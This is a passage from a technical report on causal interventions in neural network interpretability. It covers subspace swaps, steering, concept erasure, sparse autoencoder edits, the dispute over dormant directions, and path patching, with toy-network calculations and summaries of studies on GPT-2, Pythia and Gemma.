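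The old definition compares the two models only on states that some input produces, so both descriptions satisfy it. This causes no trouble with fixed values, because two different constants always give visibly different results. Massidda and colleagues revised the definition to compare the rules on every combination of values, including those that never occur. When X₁ = X₂ = 1, the sum is 2, which is even, so only the second description satisfies the revised definition. They prove that each low-level intervention then corresponds to exactly one high-level intervention. In a real network, checking this condition directly requires testing the kind of unnatural states that make patching results hard to interpret.

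The type of an intervention can also change between levels. Massidda and colleagues describe a circuit that adds two bits, y₁ and y₂, and stores the sum as two binary digits. Fixing the last digit at 1 is a fixed-value intervention on the circuit. In a high-level model with one variable for the whole sum, the same intervention replaces the rule y₁ + y₂ with 2y₁y₂ + 1, so the sum still depends on the inputs and can be 1 or 3. Similarly, fixing one neuron in a group that represents a concept may change how the network computes the concept without fixing the concept's value. Conversely, doubling an integer is a soft intervention, but the result is always even, so doubling is a fixed-value intervention in a model that tracks only whether the integer is even.

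## Interventions that modify the existing computation

The rule m = a + 1 replaces the network's original rule for m. A researcher can also keep the original rule and alter its result, for instance by adding 1. In the toy network, m then equals 2a + 1, and the outputs for the three inputs are 3, 10 and 21 instead of 2, 8 and 18.

A *transforming intervention* is a function that takes a mechanism and returns another mechanism, such as "add 1 to whatever m computes". Geiger and colleagues call it an "interventional" and show that it includes the types described so far. A soft intervention is a constant function, because it returns the same new mechanism whatever the old one was. A fixed-value intervention is a constant function that returns a mechanism whose output is always the same value.

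Anyone who knows that m = 2a can get the same outputs as "add 1" with the soft intervention m = 2a + 1, but "add 1" applies to any mechanism. If fine-tuning changed the rule to m = 3a, "add 1" would give 3a + 1, while the soft intervention would still set m to 2a + 1. After do(m = 6), "add 1" gives 7. A researcher who tries the same steering vector on a model before and after fine-tuning relies on being able to add it to whatever the model computes.

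Without restrictions, the class of transforming interventions is too large to be useful, because an intervention can act on several variables together and turn any model into any other with the same variables. For example, applying a single transformation once and then twice to a model without loops produces the two looped models near the start of this report, one with no solution and one with two. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for families of transformations that behave as if they set variables.

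### Features spread over several neurons

Researchers need interventions that modify the existing computation because a feature often doesn't have its own neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping subspaces of its activations. Replacing a neuron's whole mechanism therefore changes every concept the neuron contributes to.

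Suppose later layers use the sum of two neurons in the same layer for one purpose and their difference (the first minus the second) for another. A researcher wants to move only the sum from a source run to a base run.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Source run | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Patch neuron 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Patch both neurons | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
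| Patch the sum | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Patching neuron 1 produces a sum that neither run had, and patching both neurons changes the difference as well as the sum. The operation in the last row sets the sum to 6 and preserves the difference, as the researcher wanted, although neither neuron has its source value or its base value. If n₁ and n₂ are what the neurons would have computed, the new values are (6 + n₁ − n₂)/2 and (6 − n₁ + n₂)/2. Both values depend on the original mechanisms of both neurons, so they change with the base run. For example, the same operation changes (0, 8) to (−1, 7).

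The general method is to compute the activations, convert them to new coordinates, overwrite one coordinate and convert back. Geiger and colleagues require the conversion to be invertible, so that it loses no information, and call it a bijective translation. In one of their examples, two neurons encode two binary inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the axes back gives one coordinate per input.

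"Set the sum to 6" is ambiguous unless we specify what stays fixed. Holding the difference at −2 gives (2, 4), while holding neuron 1 at its base value gives (1, 5). Researchers usually avoid this ambiguity by using perpendicular axes and changing the activations only along the chosen direction.

A *subspace swap* does this with a value from another run. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

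h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

In the example, v is (1, 1)/√2, the bracket is 2/√2, and the swap adds (1, 1) to the base state (1, 3). Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. A common way to find v is to train it until the swaps have the intended effect on the output.

### When a modification behaves like setting a variable

Two properties make fixed-value interventions easy to reason about. If they target different variables, their order doesn't matter, so setting a and then m is the same as setting m and then a. If they target the same variable, only the last one takes effect. Geiger and colleagues call these properties commutativity and left-annihilativity, and call a family of interventions with the same structure as fixed-value interventions an *intervention algebra*.

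An example of a less obvious family of interventions uses a model whose variables are whole numbers. Each intervention lets the original mechanism compute its number, then replaces one digit. If the number is 472, setting the tens digit to 5, then the ones digit to 0, then the tens digit to 9 gives 452, 450 and 490. Setting just the tens digit to 9 and the ones digit to 0, in either order, also gives 490. A researcher can treat the tens digit as a variable with values 0 to 9, even though the model has no such variable.

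Geiger and colleagues generalize this with a representation theorem. They prove that any family of operations with the two properties corresponds to fixed-value interventions on a new set of variables, one per target, whose values are the operations themselves. In any sequence of these operations, we can delete each one that a later operation on the same target overwrites, then sort the rest by target. This leaves at most one operation per target, just as a fixed-value intervention assigns at most one value to each variable. Soft interventions on single variables also have the two properties, and in their case the values are whole rules.

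Negation lacks the last-one-wins property, which requires that applying an operation twice have the same effect as applying it once. If X is 0 or 1 and the operation flips whatever X computes, applying it twice restores the original value. Some operations meet this requirement but still lack the property. "Raise m to 4 if it would otherwise be lower" has the same effect twice as once, but following it with "raise m to 3 if it would otherwise be lower" leaves the minimum at 4, so the later operation doesn't override the earlier one.

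The two conditions are weak. Individual neurons satisfy them, as does every one of the infinitely many sets of perpendicular directions. Geiger and colleagues accept this and treat the usefulness of any particular set as a hypothesis to test by experiment. They also allow curved coordinates, since some networks may store features that no straight direction isolates. They cite "onion" representations, which Csordás and colleagues (2024) found in simple recurrent networks.

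### Steering, erasure and feature edits

The usual ways of editing a feature differ on these conditions. Below, h is the activation vector and v a direction of length 1.

| Operation | New activation | Twice on the same target | On two targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | Strengths add up | Order is irrelevant |
| Clamping | h + (c − v · h)v | Last value wins | Order is irrelevant if the directions are perpendicular |
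| Subspace swap | Clamping, with c from a source run | Last value wins | As for clamping |
| Concept erasure | h − (v · h)v | Second time has no effect | As for clamping |
| Autoencoder feature edit | h + (c − z)d | Last value wins if the encoder reads back c | Order can matter |

*Steering* adds a fixed vector to an activation, often the average activation on prompts that show some concept minus the average on prompts that don't. This shifts the activation instead of assigning it a value, so adding the vector twice shifts it twice as far. The final activation depends on the starting one, so you can't determine it just from a report that a model was steered "at strength 4".

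Clamping sets an activation's coordinate along a direction to a chosen value, whatever its starting value. Successive clamps can interfere if their directions aren't perpendicular. For example, let v be (1, 0) and w be (0.6, 0.8), and start from (0, 0). Clamping the coordinate along v to 1 and then the coordinate along w to 1 gives (1.24, 0.32), while the opposite order gives (1, 0.8). In both cases, the second clamp changes the coordinate set by the first from 1 to 1.24.

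*Concept erasure* removes the component of h along a direction or subspace thought to carry a concept, which amounts to clamping that component at zero. For example, Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. In the test Geiger and colleagues describe, erasing "dog" from a captioning model should worsen its captions for pictures of dogs without changing its other captions. The matching high-level model has a switch for whether the concept is erased but no variable for the concept's value, so erasure can show that a network uses a concept but not how it uses it.

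To edit a feature in a sparse autoencoder, the researcher overwrites its coefficient and rebuilds the activation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also adds back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, so that any change in behaviour comes from the edit alone. With the standard decoder, this gives the formula in the table, where z is the feature's old coefficient and d is its direction. The edits satisfy both conditions within the list of coefficients, because each coefficient is a separate entry, but they can violate them once the activation is rebuilt, because running the encoder again may not return the coefficients the researcher chose. Geiger and colleagues therefore count an autoencoder as only an approximate change of coordinates.

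Steering also differs from a subspace swap in that it can succeed on a variable the network doesn't normally use. Give the toy network one more variable, e, which is 0 for every input, and let y = a × m + e. Adding 5 to e raises every output by 5, so e can be used to control the output. But swapping e between runs changes nothing, because e is always 0, and it plays no part in how the network computes 2, 8 and 18. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering may reveal how to control a network's reasoning without revealing how the network reasons. Joshi and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024) for cases of the opposite failure, in which a probe reads a concept accurately but steering along the same direction doesn't change behaviour reliably.

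### How selective feature edits are

Autoencoders find features without labels, which would be a great advantage if editing those features controlled a model well. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, reports in its subtitle that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Mueller and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that autoencoders generally do worse than simple methods that use labels, such as probes and differences of averages. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", based on AxBench ratings for two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it and labels from Stack Exchange forums.

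Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose the feature. Arad and colleagues (2025), cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. A researcher who picks the feature that best matches a concept in the text may therefore be steering with the wrong one.

Benchmarks of this kind steer one concept at a time, so Mueller and colleagues measured what else changes. They used a grammar to generate sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In recordings alone, most features predicted only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features.

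They then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest recorded activation. A probe on the model's last layer measured how much each concept changed. *Selectivity* is the size of the change in the intended value divided by the summed changes in all values of the other concepts. *Independence* is the effect of a value's own feature on that value divided by the summed effects on it of the features for other concepts.

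Across autoencoder designs, models and training sets, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76. A score below 1 means that the sum of the seven to nine unintended changes exceeded the intended one, but each unintended change may be much smaller. With nine, a selectivity of 0.3 means that the average unintended change was about 37% as large as the intended one, which is still far from changing one concept at a time. Selectivity reached 1.29 for the best individual concepts.

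When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, each concept changed by almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the features barely interacted. Features can combine this way and still have poor selectivity. Suppose feature A adds 2 to sentiment and 1 to tense, while feature B adds 1 to sentiment and 2 to tense. Together they add 3 to both concepts, the sum of their separate effects, yet neither feature affects only one concept. Mueller and colleagues warn that training features to be perpendicular may therefore not yield independent mechanisms. Their evidence covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, and such strong steering probably takes the activations outside their normal range.

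Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, are more hopeful about perpendicular features. They assume that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions and that the network reads each feature by taking the activation's dot product with its direction. Pushing feature j by δ then changes the reading of feature k by δ times the overlap (the dot product) of their directions. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the output. The part that comes from the intervention is proportional to

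δ² (d − 1) μ

where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared overlap between two of them. Doubling the push quadruples this term, and perpendicular features would make it zero.

But if there are more features than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. An inequality quoted by Miller and colleagues implies that, for d features in m dimensions, (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle reach this minimum. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, so each direction's squared overlaps with the other two add up to 0.5, which is 3/2 − 1. Training can even out the overlaps but can't remove them. In practice, an autoencoder that keeps only the largest coefficients will ignore many of the small disturbances.

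To test the idea, Miller and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty for overlap, and then fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems. They found 12 features for male first names. Whenever one of these was active, they switched it off and switched on the feature for another name. Over 3,960 trials, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with none, and accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. In one demonstration, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

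On at least one measure, the benefit didn't grow steadily with the penalty. The two intermediate penalties made the rest of the text less similar to the unedited answer than no penalty did (0.746 and 0.730, against 0.763), and the strongest penalty raised the similarity only to 0.773. The stable accuracy is also weak evidence that the edits were isolated, because a person's name doesn't affect the answer to a maths problem, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Both studies could be right, because reducing overlap removes one cause of side effects but not every cause. If later layers use a single direction for both sentiment and tense, making it perpendicular to other directions won't separate sentiment from tense.

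### The dispute over dormant directions

A subspace swap can produce the intended output through a part of the network that normally has no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is always 0. The network therefore normally copies x through h₃ alone.

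Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5:

| Swapped direction | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, but swapping along their combined direction has as much effect as swapping h₃. The two runs differ along this direction because their h₁ values differ, and the swap adds half of that difference to h₂, which does affect the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the combined direction carries x.

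Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the smallest GPT-2, on the task where the model must pick the name that appears only once. They trained two directions to carry the information about which name comes first, one in the hidden neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and one in the residual stream. The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state are disconnected from its output. To test for a dormant pathway, they removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions, its *null part*, and repeated the swap. They measured the percentage of the logit margin between the right and wrong names that each swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

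| What they swapped | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part that can't influence anything by itself eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, while the stream direction kept most of its effect. The first row is another reason for caution, because replacing one direction had a far larger effect than replacing the whole hidden state. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". They acknowledge that the layer could instead have two subspaces that both carry the information and normally cancel out. But they consider this unlikely, because their evidence suggests that almost every MLP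 layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair.

They also connect the effect to fact editing. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the layer's weights, so an edit could also work through a dormant pathway. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts successfully at layers where tracing did not detect them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train directions. They argue that the test would also reject h₃, which everyone agrees is a genuine direction. Relative to the output weights (0, 2, 1), the h₃ direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along the remainder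 moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. The formula for a swap requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss.) Even with rescaling, the test can't separate h₃ from the suspicious direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 in the three-unit network, because the output is a single number and only one direction affects it. Both have the same rescaled remainder, so both pass. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect and looks more genuine than h₃. The test can be more informative in the MLP layer, which writes 768 numbers.

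Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that a genuine feature will often have a null part, because inputs make activations vary in many directions and nothing keeps this variation out of the directions that later weights ignore. On this view, such a part is a property of the network rather than a sign of error. Makelov and colleagues concede a similar point about their small example, where rotating the hidden units makes the suspicious direction play the role of h₃, but they reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the boundaries between components are meaningful, which the algebraic conditions don't settle.

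The two groups also read the MLP result differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing, because only 4% of answers flipped, compared with about 70% for their own stream direction. They add that the margin can fall by half without changing any prediction, as when a probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average margin was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that margin lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such contributions together would flip the answer.

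Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to make the model give the source run's answer, and may not work for any other fact.

Both groups agree that the residual stream direction carries the position of the names and that the MLP layer contributes little. Wu and colleagues traced the information mainly to one attention layer. Intervening on a direction learned in that layer's combined output flipped about 48% of answers, but intervening on directions learned separately for each of its heads flipped none.

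## Edge and path interventions: changing a value for some of its uses only

The interventions so far change a variable for everything that uses it. When a researcher sets a to 3 in the toy network, the rules for m and y both receive 3, and the output doesn't show how much each use contributed. An edge intervention changes the value for only one of these uses.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define three levels of intervention. A *node intervention* assigns a value to a variable, and every child of the variable receives it. An *edge intervention* assigns a value to a single arrow, so only the child at the end of that arrow receives it. A *path intervention* changes the first variable in a chain of arrows, but only for its influence along that chain.

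They define the result by *recursive substitution*. To compute y, take each of its parents in turn. If the intervention assigns a value to the arrow from that parent, use that value. Otherwise, work out the parent's value by the same procedure. The recursion ends because the graph has no loops. Here are the results for the toy network at input 1, where a is normally 1:

| Arrows set to 3 | a as used by m | a as used by y | m | y |
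|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a → m | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| a → y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The two middle rows give the same output only because y is twice the product of the two uses of a. The value of m shows that they are different experiments.

The last row is the node intervention do(a = 3). An edge intervention reduces to a node intervention if, for each variable it changes, every outgoing arrow that can still influence the outcome carries the same new value. For example, x has arrows to a and d, but d has no outgoing arrows, so setting x to 3 for a alone makes y 18, just as do(x = 3) does.

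Path interventions are even more general than edge interventions. Suppose we set x to 3 only along the chain x → a → m → y. Then a has to be 3 as an input to m and 1 as an input to y, which makes y 6. Assigning values to the arrows leaving x can't do this, because both chains from x to y start with the arrow x → a. A path intervention reduces to an edge intervention if all the relevant chains that start with the same arrow carry the same value. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also require that no chain is the beginning of another. Otherwise x → a → m and x → a → m → y could assign conflicting values to the same influence.

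### Direct and indirect effects

Changing a from 1 to 3 raises y by 16. Changing it for only one of its two uses raises y by 4, whichever use it is, so the separate effects add up to 8. The other 8 appears only when both uses change, because the larger a then multiplies a larger m.

To get effects that add up, we can change one use first and then measure the second change from there. Write Y(i, M(j)) for the output when y receives i as the value of a, while m receives j. Then

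Y(3, M(3)) − Y(1, M(1)) = [Y(3, M(3)) − Y(3, M(1))] + [Y(3, M(1)) − Y(1, M(1))]

16 = 12 + 4

The first bracket is the *indirect effect*, which passes through m, and the second is the *direct effect*. If we change the use by m first, the sum is still 16, but the direct effect is 12 and the indirect effect is 4. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) calls the effect of the first change "pure" and the effect of the second "total". So m accounts for either 75% or 25% of the change, the same two figures that noising and denoising gave. Neither figure is more correct. They differ because y is a product, and they would agree in a network that added its inputs.

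A *controlled direct effect* instead holds m at a chosen constant c while a changes. In the toy network, the effect is 3c − c = 2c, which is 0 if c is 0 and 12 if c is 6. A report of "the direct effect of a" therefore has to specify how m was set.

Courts also ask about direct effects. Robins and colleagues repeat Pearl's example from an American employment case, in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The pure direct effect of race fits that question, with the employee's qualifications as the intermediate variable.

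### Two formulas that agree on every input

*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) uses the distributive law to show what edge interventions can add. Its example compares two models with inputs x, y and z and a single visible output W. One computes W = x(y + z), with one multiplication, and the other computes W = xy + xz, with two. Both give the same W for every setting of the inputs, so setting inputs and reading W can't distinguish them.

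Let x be 2 and let y and z be 1, so that W is 4 in both models. If we change x to 3 only where it enters the first multiplication, the first model gives 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 and the second gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The first model has only one arrow leaving x, so the change is equivalent to do(x = 3). In the second model, x is still 2 in the other multiplication.

The example works only if the internal steps are hidden. If a researcher could set the result of each addition and multiplication, node interventions would distinguish the models too. In the toy network, do(m = 6) has the same effect on y as setting the arrow a → m to 3, and setting a to 3 while holding m at 2 reproduces the change to a → y. As with a soft intervention, a researcher with full access can imitate an edge intervention on any one input by setting the child to the value the edge intervention would have given it. For neural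 networks, then, edge interventions reveal nothing that node interventions can't, but they specify which combination of values to set when testing one connection.

Orujlu and colleagues also allow an intervention to put a new rule on an arrow instead of a constant. For example, y could receive a + 1 while m still receives a, which makes y 4 at input 1. They warn that a rule with several inputs can usually be split into separate channels in more than one way, so an intervention on a channel has a definite meaning only if the channel corresponds to something an experimenter can target, such as a synapse, or if the researcher states which split they used.

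### A variable that must take two values at once

We can easily compute Y(3, M(1)) for the toy network, but we can't observe its equivalent for a patient, which is another instance of the fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose a drug affects survival both directly and through a dangerous side effect. The direct effect depends on how the patient would fare if they took the drug but the side effect were only as severe as it would have been without the drug.

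Average effects may still be identified from data, depending on what one assumes. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen compare two causal models with the same graph. The *single-world* model assumes that certain responses are independent when they belong to the same set of assignments. In this example, the side effects a patient would have on the drug must be unrelated to how well that patient would survive on the drug with any given level of side effects. The *multiple-worlds* model also assumes independence between responses to conflicting assignments, so the side effects *without* the drug must be unrelated to survival *with* it. If every variable is observed, the results are:

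| Intervention | Single-world | Multiple-worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Identified | Identified |
| Edge, reducible to a node intervention | Identified | Identified |
| Edge, not reducible | Not identified | Identified |
| Path, not reducible to an edge intervention | Not identified | Not identified |

For the third row, the stronger model gives a formula. If no background variables complicate the picture,

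E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y | a, m] P(m | a′)

We average the survival of people who took treatment a at each level of side effects, weighting each level by its frequency among people who took a′. In the fourth row, some variable has to take two values at once, as a did for the chain from x through m. Writers on mediation call such a variable a *recanting witness*. Additional assumptions can remove the problem. For example, every path intervention is identified in a linear model with independent, normally distributed noise.

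A randomised trial can in principle test the single-world assumptions, but it generally can't test the additional ones. Robins and colleagues describe a case where the additional assumptions fail without any sign of it. In a trial, researchers randomly assign ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The drug can provoke an immune reaction that harms the eyes, so participants have access to a clinic that treats the reaction. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin and have no clinic.

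Some people are more willing than others to accept treatment. Outside the trial, this willingness affects people's sight only through whether they take ivermectin. Inside the trial, it affects who accepts help at the clinic but not who gets ivermectin. It doesn't influence both the drug and the outcome in either setting, so analyzing each setting separately reveals no problem. But suppose we want to know how people would fare if they chose ivermectin for themselves and also had the clinic. Willingness would then affect both the drug and the outcome, and the formula would give the wrong answer. No experiment that assigns only trial membership and ivermectin would reveal the error.

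Robins and colleagues propose replacing such questions with ones about separate components of the treatment. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other ingredients of cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. The heart-attack rate among smokers who somehow had the blood pressure of non-smokers would then equal the rate among people who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. Researchers can predict that rate from data on smokers and people who have quit, if nothing responds directly to both components and no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can check the prediction. In the ivermectin example, the corresponding test would offer the clinic to people who choose the drug for themselves.

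Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that an experimenter may be able to construct the conflicting responses for some units, such as "logic gates in a digital circuit". A forward pass is such a unit. To compute Y(3, M(1)), a researcher runs the toy network at input 1, saves m = 2, and runs it again with a at 3 and m held at 2. This requires no independence assumption. It also works when there is a recanting witness, because the code can compute a twice and pass one copy to each computation that uses it. Splitting a into two components only requires storing two numbers, without an equivalent of a nicotine-free cigarette.

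Saved activations alone would not be enough, even with the multiple-worlds assumptions. The formula requires the average of y when a is 3 and m is 2, and no ordinary run produces that combination.

### Path patching, step by step

A transformer's residual stream is a running sum, so every earlier component contributes a term directly to the input of each later one. This makes the earlier component a parent of the later one, even if ten layers lie between them.

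The sum also makes edge interventions simple to carry out. If s is the stream that a later component would normally receive, a researcher can change the contribution of one earlier head h for that component alone by giving it

s − h_base + h_source

while all the other components receive s. (The normalisation step then rescales the sum, so the effect of one term still depends somewhat on the others.)

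The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer. Between these components, the starting vector and the final logits there are 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. There are far more paths. A path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them at each attention layer, and can go through or skip each MLP layer, which gives 26¹² paths from start to finish, or about 10¹⁷, ignoring the choice of token position.

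Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* to measure the influence of one attention head, the sender, on a later component, the receiver. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) describes the same technique as four forward passes:

1. Run the base prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the source prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its source value. Hold all other attention heads at their base values, and record what reaches the receiver.
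4. Run the base prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and compare the output with that of the first run.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 separates the direct effect from indirect effects. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out this step and acknowledges that its scores therefore include influence through intermediate components and don't establish that two heads communicate directly. In the toy network, with a as the sender and y as the receiver, holding m fixed gives 6 and letting it respond gives 18.

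Which effects count as direct depends on the list of components. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in step 3, so their direct effects include routes through MLP layers and exclude only routes through other attention heads.

If the receiver is the final logits, the frozen heads can't compensate for the change. Path patching therefore measures a name mover's contribution in the intact model, which ordinary ablation understated because the backup heads compensated for its removal.

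### From one edge to any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that no intermediate result has more than one user. Wherever two components use the same result, each gets its own copy of the computation that produced it, all the way back to the input. The rewritten network has one copy of the input for each path. The toy network becomes

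y = x₁ × 2x₂

where x₁ belongs to the path x → a → y and x₂ to the path through m. With both copies at 1, y is 2 as before. Setting x₂ to 3 gives 6, the result of the path intervention described earlier. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect, applied to a deterministic system.

A hypothesis is then a list of the paths that matter for some behaviour. To test it, they give the original text to the listed paths and a different text to all the others. If the list is right, the output should stay the same. (This is a simple case of causal scrubbing, a more general test.)

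They applied the test to *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the earlier "Nathan" makes GPT-2 assign a much higher probability to "athan" as the next token. In the standard account, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer then attends to an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

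In a two-layer model with only attention layers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found two induction heads and tested whether the paths in this account explained their effect. On a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as claiming that the two heads don't matter at all, the account explained 28.2%. They then added paths in three rounds:

| Paths included | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
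| Plus information about the same token from other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Plus matches on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Plus a general tendency of one head to repeat earlier tokens | 73.5% |

The standard account had identified the right heads but left out most of what they did. Testing nodes alone could not have shown this, because the account already included the two heads.

A high score shows that the listed paths are enough to reproduce the behaviour on the tested texts, but unlisted paths may also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical parts. Any list that includes a majority of the parts scores perfectly, even if it leaves out almost half of them.

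### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how the smallest GPT-2 chooses between two names, the task on which Zhang and Nanda later compared noise with replacement. Their source prompts had the same wording but three unrelated names. They worked backwards from the output:

- **Which heads affect the logits directly?** Patching the three name movers sharply lowered the margin between the right and wrong names. Patching two other heads raised it, because these normally work against the right name.
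- **Which heads affect where the name movers look?** With the name movers' queries as the receiver, four heads stood out. Patching them made the name movers attend more to the repeated name, so their normal role is to steer attention away from it.
- **Which heads do those four depend on?** With their values as the receiver, Wang and colleagues found heads that detect that a name has already appeared, including two induction heads.

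The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, including the backup heads. With every other head mean-ablated, it kept 87% of the model's average margin of 3.56 logits. This result is stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the connections between them, because ablating the other heads leaves all the connections among the 26 in place.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was missing parts by removing the same heads from it and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, the two should then do equally well. This was roughly true for randomly chosen sets of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original margin, so the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

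The proposed chain of heads led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When an added sentence repeated the other name, the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated the same name again, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

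### Searching for edges automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and researchers soon automated it. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) first removes unneeded nodes, then works backwards from the last layers, patching the remaining edges one at a time. It keeps an edge only if patching it drops the model's performance below a threshold. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the indirect-object study, and colleagues published an automated search the same year.

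*Edge attribution patching* replaces this edge-by-edge testing with estimates from gradients. For an edge from u to v, the score is

(u_source − u_base) · ∂(output measure) / ∂(input of v)

In the toy network, with base input 1 and source input 3, a changes by 2. The gradient through each of its two arrows is also 2, so each arrow scores 4. Each score is exactly the effect of changing that arrow alone, but the two scores don't include the additional 8 that comes from changing both together.

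A refinement, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient over several inputs between the base and the source. In the toy network, the gradient through each arrow rises steadily from 2 to 6 and averages 4, so each arrow scores 8, for a total of 16. The method divides the interaction equally between the two uses, which is a third way to split the same total.

### How the edge methods score

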